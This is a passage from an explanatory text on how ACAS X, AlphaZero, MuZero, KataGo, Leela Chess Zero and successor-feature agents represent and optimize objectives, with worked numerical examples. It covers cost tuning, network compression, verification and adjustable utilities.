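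As with any planner, the designers can change the objective by editing a number and running the solver again. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the penalty for an alert from 0 to 1 to see how much safety they would lose by alerting less often. When they raised it from 0.01 to 0.1, the system alerted much less often than TCAS and still had fewer near collisions in encounters modeled on radar data. To discourage descents near the ground, the designers would also have to add height above the ground to the state.

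### Tuning the costs

Holland and colleagues describe fifteen months of tuning, in which the team produced nine versions of the table. They tested the versions on millions of simulated encounters and replayed more than 100,000 recorded ones, comparing the results with those of TCAS. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually. When they found behavior that pilots or controllers would not accept, they changed the costs and solved the problem again.

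The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. An infinite penalty violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite penalty. It therefore bans a second reversal even when that reversal would prevent a near collision.

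Early versions also issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more orders to climb or descend. The team therefore added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. In simulation, the final version had a 59% lower collision risk than TCAS and issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts.

The costs are therefore a poor guide to how bad anyone thinks a reversal is compared with a collision. The designers adjusted them until the system behaved acceptably. Adjusting the costs could not fix every fault. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues described in 2012 issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because its model of aircraft movement did not include such approaches. The designers developed a separate variant, with its own table, for these operations.

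### The table on the aircraft

The aircraft carries the finished values of J(s, a). Every second, the system updates its belief b from its sensor readings and picks the advisory with the lowest average cost:

advisory = argmin over a of Σs b(s) J(s, a)

In one simulated encounter with the early model, descending had an expected cost of 0.012, staying silent 0.013 and climbing 0.020, so the system told the pilot to descend.

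These numbers no longer show the separate costs. Ignoring the smaller items, the 0.013 for staying silent could come from a 1.3% chance of a near collision, or from a guaranteed later alert, which costs 0.01, plus a 0.3% chance of a near collision. If the designers doubled the cost of a near collision and the later advisories stayed the same, the value would rise to 0.026 in the first case and 0.016 in the second. An engineer couldn't tell from the table alone which figure is correct. If she also had the transition probabilities, she could recover C(s, a) by subtracting the expected cost of the next state from J(s, a).

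Like the van program that stores finished totals, the table represents an evaluation but contains no objective that engineers could replace. To change the objective, they have to solve the problem again on the ground and upload a new table. This is still much easier than revising TCAS, because the code on the aircraft stays the same.

A table of only the best advisory for each state would be smaller, but the system needs the values to choose an advisory when the state is uncertain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the intruder will pass at a safe distance and a 40% chance that it won't. Staying silent has a penalty of 0.001 in the safe state and 0.05 in the dangerous one, while descending has a penalty of 0.012 in both. Silence is best in the more likely state, but its average penalty is 0.0206, so the aircraft should descend. Averaging is an approximation, because it assumes that the exact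 state will be known one second later.

Every entry in the table is a plain number, but people can't anticipate the system's behavior by reading millions of them. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore plotted the best advisory across slices of the table. The plots showed that the system delays its alert when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Waiting makes it clearer which aircraft will end up higher, which helps the system avoid an advisory it would later have to reverse.

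### Compressing the table into networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns. Its table for turns holds a number for each combination of 120 million states and five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to either side. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned out the original table by a factor of 180. This is too much for existing certified avionics, so in a 2016 conference paper Kyle Julian and other researchers proposed replacing the table with a neural network. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) developed the method further.

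The network was trained to reproduce the table's scores, so the penalty for a collision affected training only through those scores. The two best options often have similar scores, so a small error can change which one ranks first. Suppose the table gives a left turn −10.0 and a right turn −10.3, where higher is better. A network that outputs −10.2 and −10.1 is off by 0.2 on each, but it ranks the wrong turn first. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized errors more heavily if they lowered the score of the best option or raised the score of another. The network then reproduced 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% under an ordinary squared-error loss.

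The finished network took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size. It chose a different option from the table in 2.02% of the states, or about 2.4 million. But in 1.5 million simulated encounters it had fewer near collisions than the table, 12.7 per 100,000 encounters compared with 15.5. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoother estimates between grid points. However, the network took 50 times as long to run, so they replaced it with 45 smaller ones, each covering one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

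The smaller networks were fast enough but initially less safe than the table. One cause was a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. It created sharp jumps in the scores that the networks could not reproduce well. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the networks' outputs instead, so this part of the objective was again a separate component.

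ACAS Xu adjusts the table's scores with "online costs" before it chooses an option. One of these costs makes the system less likely to end or weaken a strong turn too early. Designers could use the costs to tune the table's behavior, but they had much less effect on the networks. Training had widened the gap between the best option's score and the others, so the same adjustment often failed to change the choice. Julian and colleagues retrained the networks to favor the options that the table would choose with the online costs included, and tested each version on 10 million simulated encounters.

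| Version | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 14.7 | 2.70% |
| First 45 networks | 18.5 | 4.75% |
| Penalty applied outside the networks | 15.6 | 4.35% |
| Networks also retrained for the online costs | 14.5 | 3.14% |

In 10 million encounters, the last version had only about 20 fewer near collisions than the table, which is probably too small a difference to mean much. It also reversed its advisories slightly more often.

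The networks still output a score for each option, but nobody can find the penalty for a near collision among their weights. To change that penalty, engineers would have to solve the original problem again and retrain the networks on the new table. Training takes about two hours per network, or a day for all 45 on four graphics processors.

### What Reluplex proved

Simulations cannot cover every possible input to a network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that can prove that a network has a given property for every input in a range, and applied it to 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units each. Each hidden unit outputs its input if this is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network can be written as linear equations plus a condition for each hidden unit. The algorithm searches for an input in the range that satisfies all of these and violates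 the property. If there is none, the property holds throughout the range.

Checking every combination of active and inactive units would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex lets some units violate their conditions and repairs them as it goes. It checks a unit's two cases separately only when repeated repairs fail.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on many:

- Six held in every network they tested. For example, 42 networks never report that the aircraft is clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead, within the specified range of inputs.
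- One, a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, held in 41 networks. The search ran out of time on the other four.
- One failed in 35 of 36 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later judged this failure acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory.
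- One failed in the only network they tested, where Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. They planned to correct this by retraining.
- The search ran out of time on the remaining property, that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

None of these properties guarantees that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a model of how both aircraft move. Because of rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, the results fall slightly short of strict proofs, but they do cover inputs between the points that a simulation tests. Researchers still use the 45 networks to test verification methods, as in *MUC-G4* (2025).

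### Explicit in the design, absent from the aircraft

Whether ACAS X has an explicit utility depends on whether we count the design process as part of the system. The designers' costs are an objective that they can replace, but the aircraft carries only the tables computed from those costs, plus a few adjustments such as the online costs. Someone who inspected only the aircraft would find no cost for a near collision, even though the designers could change a whole fleet's behavior by editing that cost and distributing new tables.

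The designers' costs don't fully describe the aircraft's behavior either. The first compressed network differed from its table in 2% of states, and the online costs can change an advisory after the solver has finished. Engineers therefore have to test the version installed on the aircraft to know what the system will do.

### Standards and deployment in 2026

By early 2026, US and European regulators had taken steps to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace, as FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports. Standards for drones were less settled. In April 2026, Reliable Robotics, which develops autonomous aircraft, announced that it had completed flight tests of a system based on ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was still finalizing its certification standards. The company also gave its data to two committees of the standards body RTCA, according to AVweb's *Reliable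 Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*.

The collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over the Potomac River in January 2025 increased political interest in the technology. FlightGlobal describes proposed US legislation that would press the FAA to plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in principle in November 2026 to require many aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions of nearby traffic, but Congress still had to approve the agreement. ACAS X can use this data, but the ADS-B In requirement would not itself require aircraft to carry ACAS X.

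In a simulation of the Potomac collision, a prototype of ACAS Xr, the helicopter version of ACAS X, would have warned the helicopter's crew of the traffic 73 seconds before the collision. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS program, told investigators that neither TCAS nor the airliner version of ACAS X would have instructed the pilots to climb or descend, because both systems suppress such instructions at low altitude. He said "you'd have to lower the inhibits" to get one.

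## What do AlphaZero and MuZero maximize when they move?

ACAS X could store a value for every state because its grid had only millions of them, but chess and Go have far too many positions for a table. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns to estimate the value of a position by playing against itself, and before each move it uses these estimates to search through possible continuations. Its successor, MuZero, also learns a substitute for the rules of the game. Anyone who reads the code can find the numbers these programs compare, but several of them could be called "the utility". Both programs ultimately choose a move by how many times the search tried it.

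Both programs descend from AlphaGo, which defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone in 2017. AlphaZero extended that method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) later that year.

### The rules, the outcome and the network

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules of each game. The search uses these rules to work out which position a sequence of moves leads to, recognize when a game is over, and score it. The score z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

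These three numbers are a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and they define an attitude to risk. A guaranteed draw is worth as much as an even gamble between winning and losing. A player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament would take the gamble, but AlphaZero has no reason to prefer it under these scores. The scores also depend only on the result, so a win by half a point in Go counts as much as a win by fifty.

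The search usually stops long before the end of the game, so AlphaZero needs a way to judge unfinished positions. A neural network with weights θ takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = fθ(s)

Here p gives a probability for each move, and v, a number between −1 and +1, estimates the expected value of z. Chess and Go have no random events, so the uncertainty is about which moves the players will make. v is trained on games in which AlphaZero played both sides, so it is a value function for AlphaZero's own way of playing. Against a beginner, AlphaZero's prospects in a difficult position may be much better than v indicates.

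During training, AlphaZero runs a search before every move and records the position, the share of the search's visits that each move received, and the eventual outcome. These shares are written π. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the outcome. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's, and the third discourages large weights. Suppose the player to move wins 70% of the games that pass through a kind of position and loses the rest. Predicting 1, a certain win, gives an average squared error of 1.2, and predicting 0 gives 1. The best prediction is 0.4, the expected outcome, with an error of 0.84.

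This loss does not reward winning, since a network that correctly predicts defeat scores as well as one that correctly predicts victory. The search pushes play toward winning by favoring moves that lead to high values of v. The network then learns to propose those moves, which gives the next search a better starting point. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as becoming "its own teacher" in this way.

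### How the search chooses

Monte Carlo tree search explores a game by running many simulations from the current position, each of which adds one position to a growing tree. AlphaZero ran 800 for each move in training. For every move in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P, the number of visits n, and the average value Q of the positions that the search reached through that move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe four phases, which AlphaZero shares:

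1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest selection score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion and evaluation: it adds that position and runs the network on it once, which gives a value v and probabilities for the next moves. If the game is over, the rules supply the value instead.
3. Backup: it returns along the path, adds one to each move's visit count and includes the new value in each move's average, counted from the point of view of the player making that move.
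4. Play: after the last simulation, it chooses a real move according to the visit counts.

The selection score is

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where N is the total number of visits to all moves from the position and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried. The table shows one selection with c = 1.5 and N = 100.

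| Move | Average value Q | Probability P | Visits n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.4 | 25 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The program explores B next. If the new position has a value of −0.44, B's average drops to 0.16 and its score to 0.25, so the following simulation explores C.

Conventional chess programs judge a move by minimax, which assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. AlphaZero instead averages over the replies its search has tried. Suppose a move allows two replies, one worth 0.6 to AlphaZero and the other −0.4. Minimax values the move at −0.4. If the search has visited the first reply 10 times and the second 30 times, the average is −0.15, and it approaches −0.4 as more simulations follow the opponent's stronger reply. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural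 network because many of the network's errors cancel out, whereas minimax can pass the largest error up to the root of the tree.

### Outcome, estimate and visit count

If the search in the table stopped at 100 simulations, AlphaZero would play A in a match because A has four times as many visits as B, even though B has the highest average value. This is sensible because B's average comes from only 15 simulations, and a few misjudged positions could account for it. If the three averages stayed the same, B would overtake A after about 130 more simulations and would have roughly 500 of the first 800 visits.

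When people speak of AlphaZero's utility, they may mean the outcome z, the values v and Q, or the visit counts. The outcome z is the utility function itself, which the rules of the game determine. The values v and Q are learned estimates of the expected outcome and may be wrong. The visit counts depend on those estimates, the network's initial probabilities, and how long the search has run. AlphaZero therefore only approximately maximizes its expected outcome, though the approximation generally improves with more search.

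*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that the shares of visits approximately solve an optimization problem, one that rewards high estimated value and penalizes departures from the network's probabilities. In the example, B's low initial probability keeps its share of visits down for the first few hundred simulations.

The scale of the outcomes also affects the search, although it would make no difference to an ideal expected-utility maximizer. Multiplying every outcome in the table by 10 would raise the three averages to 1, 2 and 0.5 while the bonuses stayed the same. C would fall from a close second to a distant third, and the search would explore less.

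AlphaZero also doesn't always play the most visited move. In training games, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so it would play A 60% of the time, C 25% and B 15%. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that it can discover moves the network underrates. Resignation, unlike the choice of move, depends directly on the value estimates. AlphaGo Zero resigns when its estimates for the current position and for the best move both fall below a threshold.

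### Playing with and without search

Silver and colleagues measured how much the search contributes by entering AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament on its own. This player ran no simulations and chose the move with the highest probability p. The other programs had five seconds per move. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
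|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to the program's rating. If the scale holds over so large a gap, the odds of the full program beating its network alone are more than 100,000 to 1. The network alone is still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat a professional champion, even though it never compares the values of different moves. It computes v for the current position but doesn't use it to choose a move. Whether such a network weighs options somewhere in its layers is a separate question, which researchers have studied in chess networks that play without search.

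AlphaZero examines fewer positions than conventional programs do because its network's probabilities direct the search to a few promising lines. In a 100-game match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero lost no games while evaluating about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search needs an exact simulator, which exists for chess but not for most real problems. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) replaces the simulator with three learned functions. The first turns recent observations, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts move probabilities and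 a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a real position.

| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The next position | The rules | A learned hidden state |
| Legal moves | The rules, throughout the tree | The real game, for the first move only |
| The end of the game | The rules stop the search and give the score | No special treatment: the search may continue past the end |
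| The value of an unfinished position | The network | The network |

When MuZero's search goes past checkmate, the network should keep predicting the same result, because it was trained as if nothing changes after a game ends. The score for a win therefore affects MuZero's search only through what the networks learned from earlier games.

Atari games also give points along the way. MuZero evaluates a simulated sequence of actions by adding the predicted rewards to the predicted value at the end, discounting the later ones. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0 for the first action, 10 for the second and a value of 50 after that. With Atari's discount factor of 0.997, the total is 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50 = 59.7. A point 1,000 steps away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one, so the program's objective differs slightly from the score on the screen. Because Atari scores vary so widely,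 MuZero rescales its averages to lie between 0 and 1 before adding the exploration bonus, so that c doesn't have to be set separately for every game.

MuZero trains its model on stretches of recorded games. It feeds the real actions into the model for five steps and compares the model's predictions with the observed rewards, the search's move probabilities and a target for the value, which in board games is the final result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without using the rules inside its search. It also set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games.

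MuZero benefited much more from search during play in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second. In Atari, it stopped improving at around 100 simulations and played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's move probabilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training, the network had learned most of what the search could add.

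### Why the model can leave things out

Nothing in MuZero's training requires a hidden state to resemble the screen or the board. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that the model learns only from its predictions of rewards, values and policies. In the paper's experiments, also training the model to predict observations made it slightly more accurate but did not change its behavior much.

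*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains why such a model may be enough. A planner uses a model to perform Bellman updates, which recompute each state's value from the predicted rewards and a function v that estimates the next states' values. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions therefore computes the same values with either model.

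Suppose a robot's next step takes it into a room whose walls are equally likely to be red or blue. The step earns no reward, the discount factor is 0.9, and either room has a value of 0.9. The correct update is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A model that always predicts red walls also gives 0.81, so its mistake is harmless. The model ignores the actual color because the objective doesn't depend on it. But if the robot's owner now wants it to find blue rooms, so that a blue room is worth 1 and a red one 0, the correct update is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the model still predicts red and gives 0.

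Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow. If the sets are large enough, only the true model remains. In their tests on small problems with models of limited capacity, planning worked better with models trained for value equivalence than with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero may outperform related systems because its training covers many policies and many functions.

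### What happened when MuZero's model judged other policies

The theory guarantees accurate values only for the policies it covers. According to He and colleagues, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits how far the model can be from value equivalence. To test how close real models come, He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then gave each model many action sequences and compared the rewards it predicted with those from the real environment.

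The predictions for the policy that had produced the training data were very accurate over a step or two but became worse over longer sequences. Errors tended to be larger for sequences of actions that MuZero was less likely to choose. In the two control problems, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model gives it a low value.

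He and colleagues then removed the network's move probabilities from the search, so that it explored all actions equally. They also replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. This search worked with the true environment as its model, but with MuZero's model it did much worse at balancing the pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. Restoring the move probabilities made planning useful again in the control problems, though in Breakout it still did no better than the network's policy alone. Besides saving time, the probabilities seem to keep the search among familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate.

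These were small environments without randomness, and MuZero normally keeps its value estimates, so the experiment doesn't show that its planning is useless. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero models with an additional network that turned hidden states back into pictures. The reconstructed boards stayed recognizable for many steps in small-board Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, but in Atari games small moving objects such as the ball soon blurred or disappeared. They found that planning could compensate for many of these errors, but that very large searches could make play worse. The difference between board games and Atari fits Schrittwieser and colleagues' results on search time.

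### In which senses do they have a utility?

The outcome scores give AlphaZero a testable as-if utility. It should prefer a certain draw to a line with a 45% chance of winning and a 55% chance of losing, and should prefer the line if these chances are reversed, though shallow searches and wrong estimates will cause exceptions. For MuZero in Atari, the corresponding utility is the discounted total of points.

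Both systems are also trained to minimize a loss, which measures how accurate their predictions are. Only the whole cycle of search and self-play favors winning.

It is unusually clear that both programs represent an evaluation. If an engineer changed B's average from 0.20 to −0.10 without changing the board, the next simulation would explore C. She can predict this from the formula without searching the network for a hidden quantity, although how the network arrives at v remains obscure. The procedural reading is therefore roughly correct for both programs. They calculate and compare expected outcomes, but they combine them with exploration bonuses and then choose moves by visit count.

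Neither system has a fully replaceable objective. Suppose a user wants AlphaZero to treat a draw as a loss. She can edit the scoring rule, and the search will use the new score whenever it reaches the end of a game. Everywhere else it will still rely on v, which was trained on the old scores. If v is 0, the position may be a certain draw, which is now worth −1, or an even chance of winning and losing, which is still worth 0. The single number doesn't distinguish these cases, just as an entry in the ACAS X table doesn't show which costs went into it. The move probabilities would also still favor the old style of play. KataGo and Leela Chess Zero, later programs based on the same approach, let users adjust part of the utility without retraining.

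Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of AlphaZero's three games, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's explicit utility is thus only the small rule that scores finished games, and its choice of moves depends mostly on a much larger learned evaluation. MuZero's search has no scoring rule. An engineer could replace its predicted rewards with new ones, but the value estimates would still reflect the old rewards, and the hidden states might lack the information needed to compute the new rewards.

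## Can a trained agent be given a different objective?

AlphaZero's value estimate already includes the value of a draw, so changing that value everywhere requires retraining the network. KataGo, which plays Go, and Leela Chess Zero avoid this by having the network predict the possible results separately and letting the search weigh them. Researchers have also trained agents that have no particular task until a user supplies a reward.

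### KataGo's score term

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu built on AlphaZero's method. In Go, the player with the higher score wins. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo's network was trained to predict the final score difference and the owner of each intersection on the board, as well as the winner. These extra predictions speed up learning because errors in predicted ownership show which part of the board the network misjudged, while a lost game shows only that something went wrong. In a test without them, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

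The predictions also give the search something to value besides winning. If x is the final score difference from the player's point of view, KataGo's utility is

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the score term, b is the width of the board, usually 19, and c sets how much points matter. Before each search, the program sets x₀ to the score the network predicts for the current position. The search averages these utilities, whereas AlphaZero's search averages v. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu, posting as lightvector, calls the quantity KataGo aims to maximize its utility.

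Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and to 0.4 after that. At 0.4, a move that is certain to gain two more points than expected adds 0.027 to the score term. A win and a loss differ by 2 in utility, so this gain is equivalent to about 1.3 percentage points of winning probability. A 5% chance of gaining 40 points also averages two points, but it adds only 0.014 because the arctangent flattens out far from x₀. Wu chose this shape to reward likely gains without making the program favor long shots.

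A program that maximizes only its chance of winning ignores the margin, so it often gives away points once safely ahead. When hopelessly behind, it rates every move as equally bad. The score term breaks ties between moves in both cases. According to KataGo's documentation, it reduces slack endgame play and makes the program strong in handicap games.

Users can change the weights KataGo gives to winning and to score when they start the program, without retraining it. The configuration file *gtp_example.cfg* gives winning a default weight of 1.0 and splits the score term into a static part with a weight of 0.10 and a dynamic part with a weight of 0.30. KataGo does not use the score term when deciding whether to resign. By default, it resigns after the win term has stayed below −0.90, a winning probability of 5%, for three turns in a row.

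KataGo's utility function changes during a game because x₀ depends on the predicted score. Suppose KataGo can either win by 20 for certain or take an even chance of winning by 10 or by 30. Under the formula in Wu's paper, it prefers the certain 20 if x₀ is 10 and the gamble if x₀ is 30. Each search has an explicit utility, but no single utility function over final scores fits both choices.

Winning still dominates KataGo's choice of moves. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the program on endgame puzzles for which an exact solver knows the best moves. In one set of 125 positions, a strong network with a short search found a move that preserved the best result 97.6% of the time, but found the move that improved the position most, by a measure from combinatorial game theory, only 85% of the time. Husna and Müller did not vary the score weights, so the gap may come from the utility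 or from what the network failed to learn.

### Leela's value for a draw

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that is also based on AlphaZero. Its early networks counted a draw as half a win. According to LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), networks since July 2019 predict separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. They can therefore distinguish positions that AlphaZero's single value would score the same, such as a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing.

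A setting called DrawScore gives the value of a draw from White's point of view. According to LCZero's *Engine parameters*, it is 0 by default, and −1 gives the scoring for Armageddon games, in which Black wins if the game is drawn. If the probabilities of a win, draw and loss for White are W, D and L, and a draw is worth d, a position is worth

W + d · D − L

The table applies this to two possible moves for White.

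| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value at d = 0 | Value at d = −0.3 | Value at d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.055 | −0.40 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

At the default setting, White should play the solid move A. If a draw is worth less than about −0.11, White should play B.

When a game has three possible results, one adjustable number is enough to represent any attitude to risk that a player who prefers winning to losing might have. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can set a win to 1 and a loss to −1, which leaves only d, the utility of a draw, to vary. Go has hundreds of possible scores, and KataGo's few weights cover only a small family of the utilities that someone might assign to those scores.

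Leela's users can also change the probabilities it predicts. LCZero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a feature called contempt, which adjusts these probabilities for a difference in strength between the players. With enough contempt, Leela may avoid a draw because it predicts that it will outplay its opponent, even though a draw is still worth 0. Someone who saw only the moves could easily mistake this for a dislike of draws.

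### Predictions learned under the old objective

DrawScore's developers had hoped for more, but LCZero reports that it had little effect on the openings the program chose. The post does not explain why, but the way the network learns may be the reason.

The network learned its probabilities from games in which both players valued a draw at 0, so the 65% for move A is the share of draws between players who are content to draw. If White needs a win, it should avoid the exchanges and repetitions that those players accepted, and it will probably win more than 30% of the time and lose more than 5%. Black should steer toward a draw, which is now worth 0.3 to it. As in AlphaZero, the search can account for these changes in play only in the moves it examines.

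The old move probabilities can also delay the search's switch to a move that is better under the new objective. Suppose there are only two moves, and the network gives A a probability of 98% and B 2% because B used to be a poor choice. With d at −0.3, B is now better by 0.085. Under AlphaZero's selection formula with c = 1.5, and with the two values held fixed, B would not overtake A in visits until about 1,100 simulations. A program that stopped at 800 would still play A, even though its search used the new objective and had the correct values for both moves. Contempt also leaves the move probabilities unchanged, and the LCZero project advises users who prepare openings with it to search at least 10,000 positions.

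### Retraining for a new objective

Training a new network for the new objective avoids this mismatch, but it takes a lot of computation and may not succeed. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a Go program modeled on AlphaGo Zero to predict the score difference on a 9×9 board, so that its search maximized expected points. They stopped after 1.4 million games, when 80,000 further games had brought no improvement. The trained program was about as strong as an early version of SAI, a similar program that had learned from wins and losses. It won 48% of its games against a version of SAI rated 3,000, and 15.5% against one rated 3,500.

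The score-based program also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. Several times it lost from a balanced position by chasing extra points too aggressively. Some of this risk-taking follows from the objective. If only points count, an even chance of winning by 20.5 or losing by 7.5 is worth 6.5 points, far more than a certain win by half a point. But the program also misjudged sacrifices, and such mistakes can lose points as well as games. KataGo's mixed utility avoids much of the problem. Wu used the score term during self-play, so KataGo's default weights are close to those used in training.

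### Successor features

Instead of training again for each objective, we can train an agent to predict what will happen and decide later how much each event is worth. Successor features do this for events that a designer lists in advance. The designer describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), such as whether a cleaning robot is on a dirty patch or in a puddle. For a policy π, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s:

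ψπ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states that follow. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(s), then the value of the action is the same weighted sum of the totals:

Qπ(s, a) = w · ψπ(s, a)

Suppose that, in discounted totals, turning left takes the robot over 3 dirty patches and 1 puddle, and turning right takes it over 1.5 dirty patches and no puddles. If a dirty patch is worth 1 and a puddle −1, turning left is worth 2 and turning right 1.5. If the owner changes the puddle's value to −2, turning left is worth only 1 and the robot should turn right. ACAS X's table could not be updated this way because it stores only the finished totals.

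The owner cannot use this method to protect a carpet if carpets are not among the features. The totals also assume that the robot will follow π after its first action, even if the new weights make π a bad policy. A common remedy is to learn the totals for several policies and always take the action with the highest value under any of them. This does at least as well as each of those policies if the predictions are accurate, but some other policy may do better.

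### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed a more general method in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). It learns its own features, along with a policy for every reward that those features can express. It starts from the successor measure Mπ(s′ | s, a), which is the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ if the agent takes action a in s and then follows π. The value of the action under any reward r is

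Q(s, a) = Σ Mπ(s′ | s, a) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. The visits depend only on the environment and the policy, and the reward enters separately.

Storing M for every pair of states and every policy would be impossible, so Touati and Ollivier approximate it with two networks that output lists of numbers. The forward network F describes where an action leads, and the backward network B describes how a state can be reached. A third list, z, labels the policies:

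M(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which the agent is in s′. The product of F and B, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is large if the agent is likely to reach s′. Putting this approximation into the formula for Q gives

z = average of r(s) B(s) over the training data

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

πz(s) = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

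The agent trains without needing a reward. It draws many random values of z, and for each one it learns to predict where the policy πz leads and adjusts πz to choose the actions that score highest. To assign a task, a user supplies a reward, the program computes z from it, and the agent follows πz. If the approximation is exact, πz always picks the action with the highest expected future reward, assuming the agent keeps following πz afterwards. A policy with that property is optimal, so one trained agent contains an optimal policy for every reward.

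In practice, z has a limited number of entries, which limits the objectives the agent can tell apart. If B assigns the same numbers to red rooms and blue rooms, and the two are equally common, then rewarding the agent for finding red rooms produces the same z, and therefore the same behavior, as rewarding it for finding blue ones.

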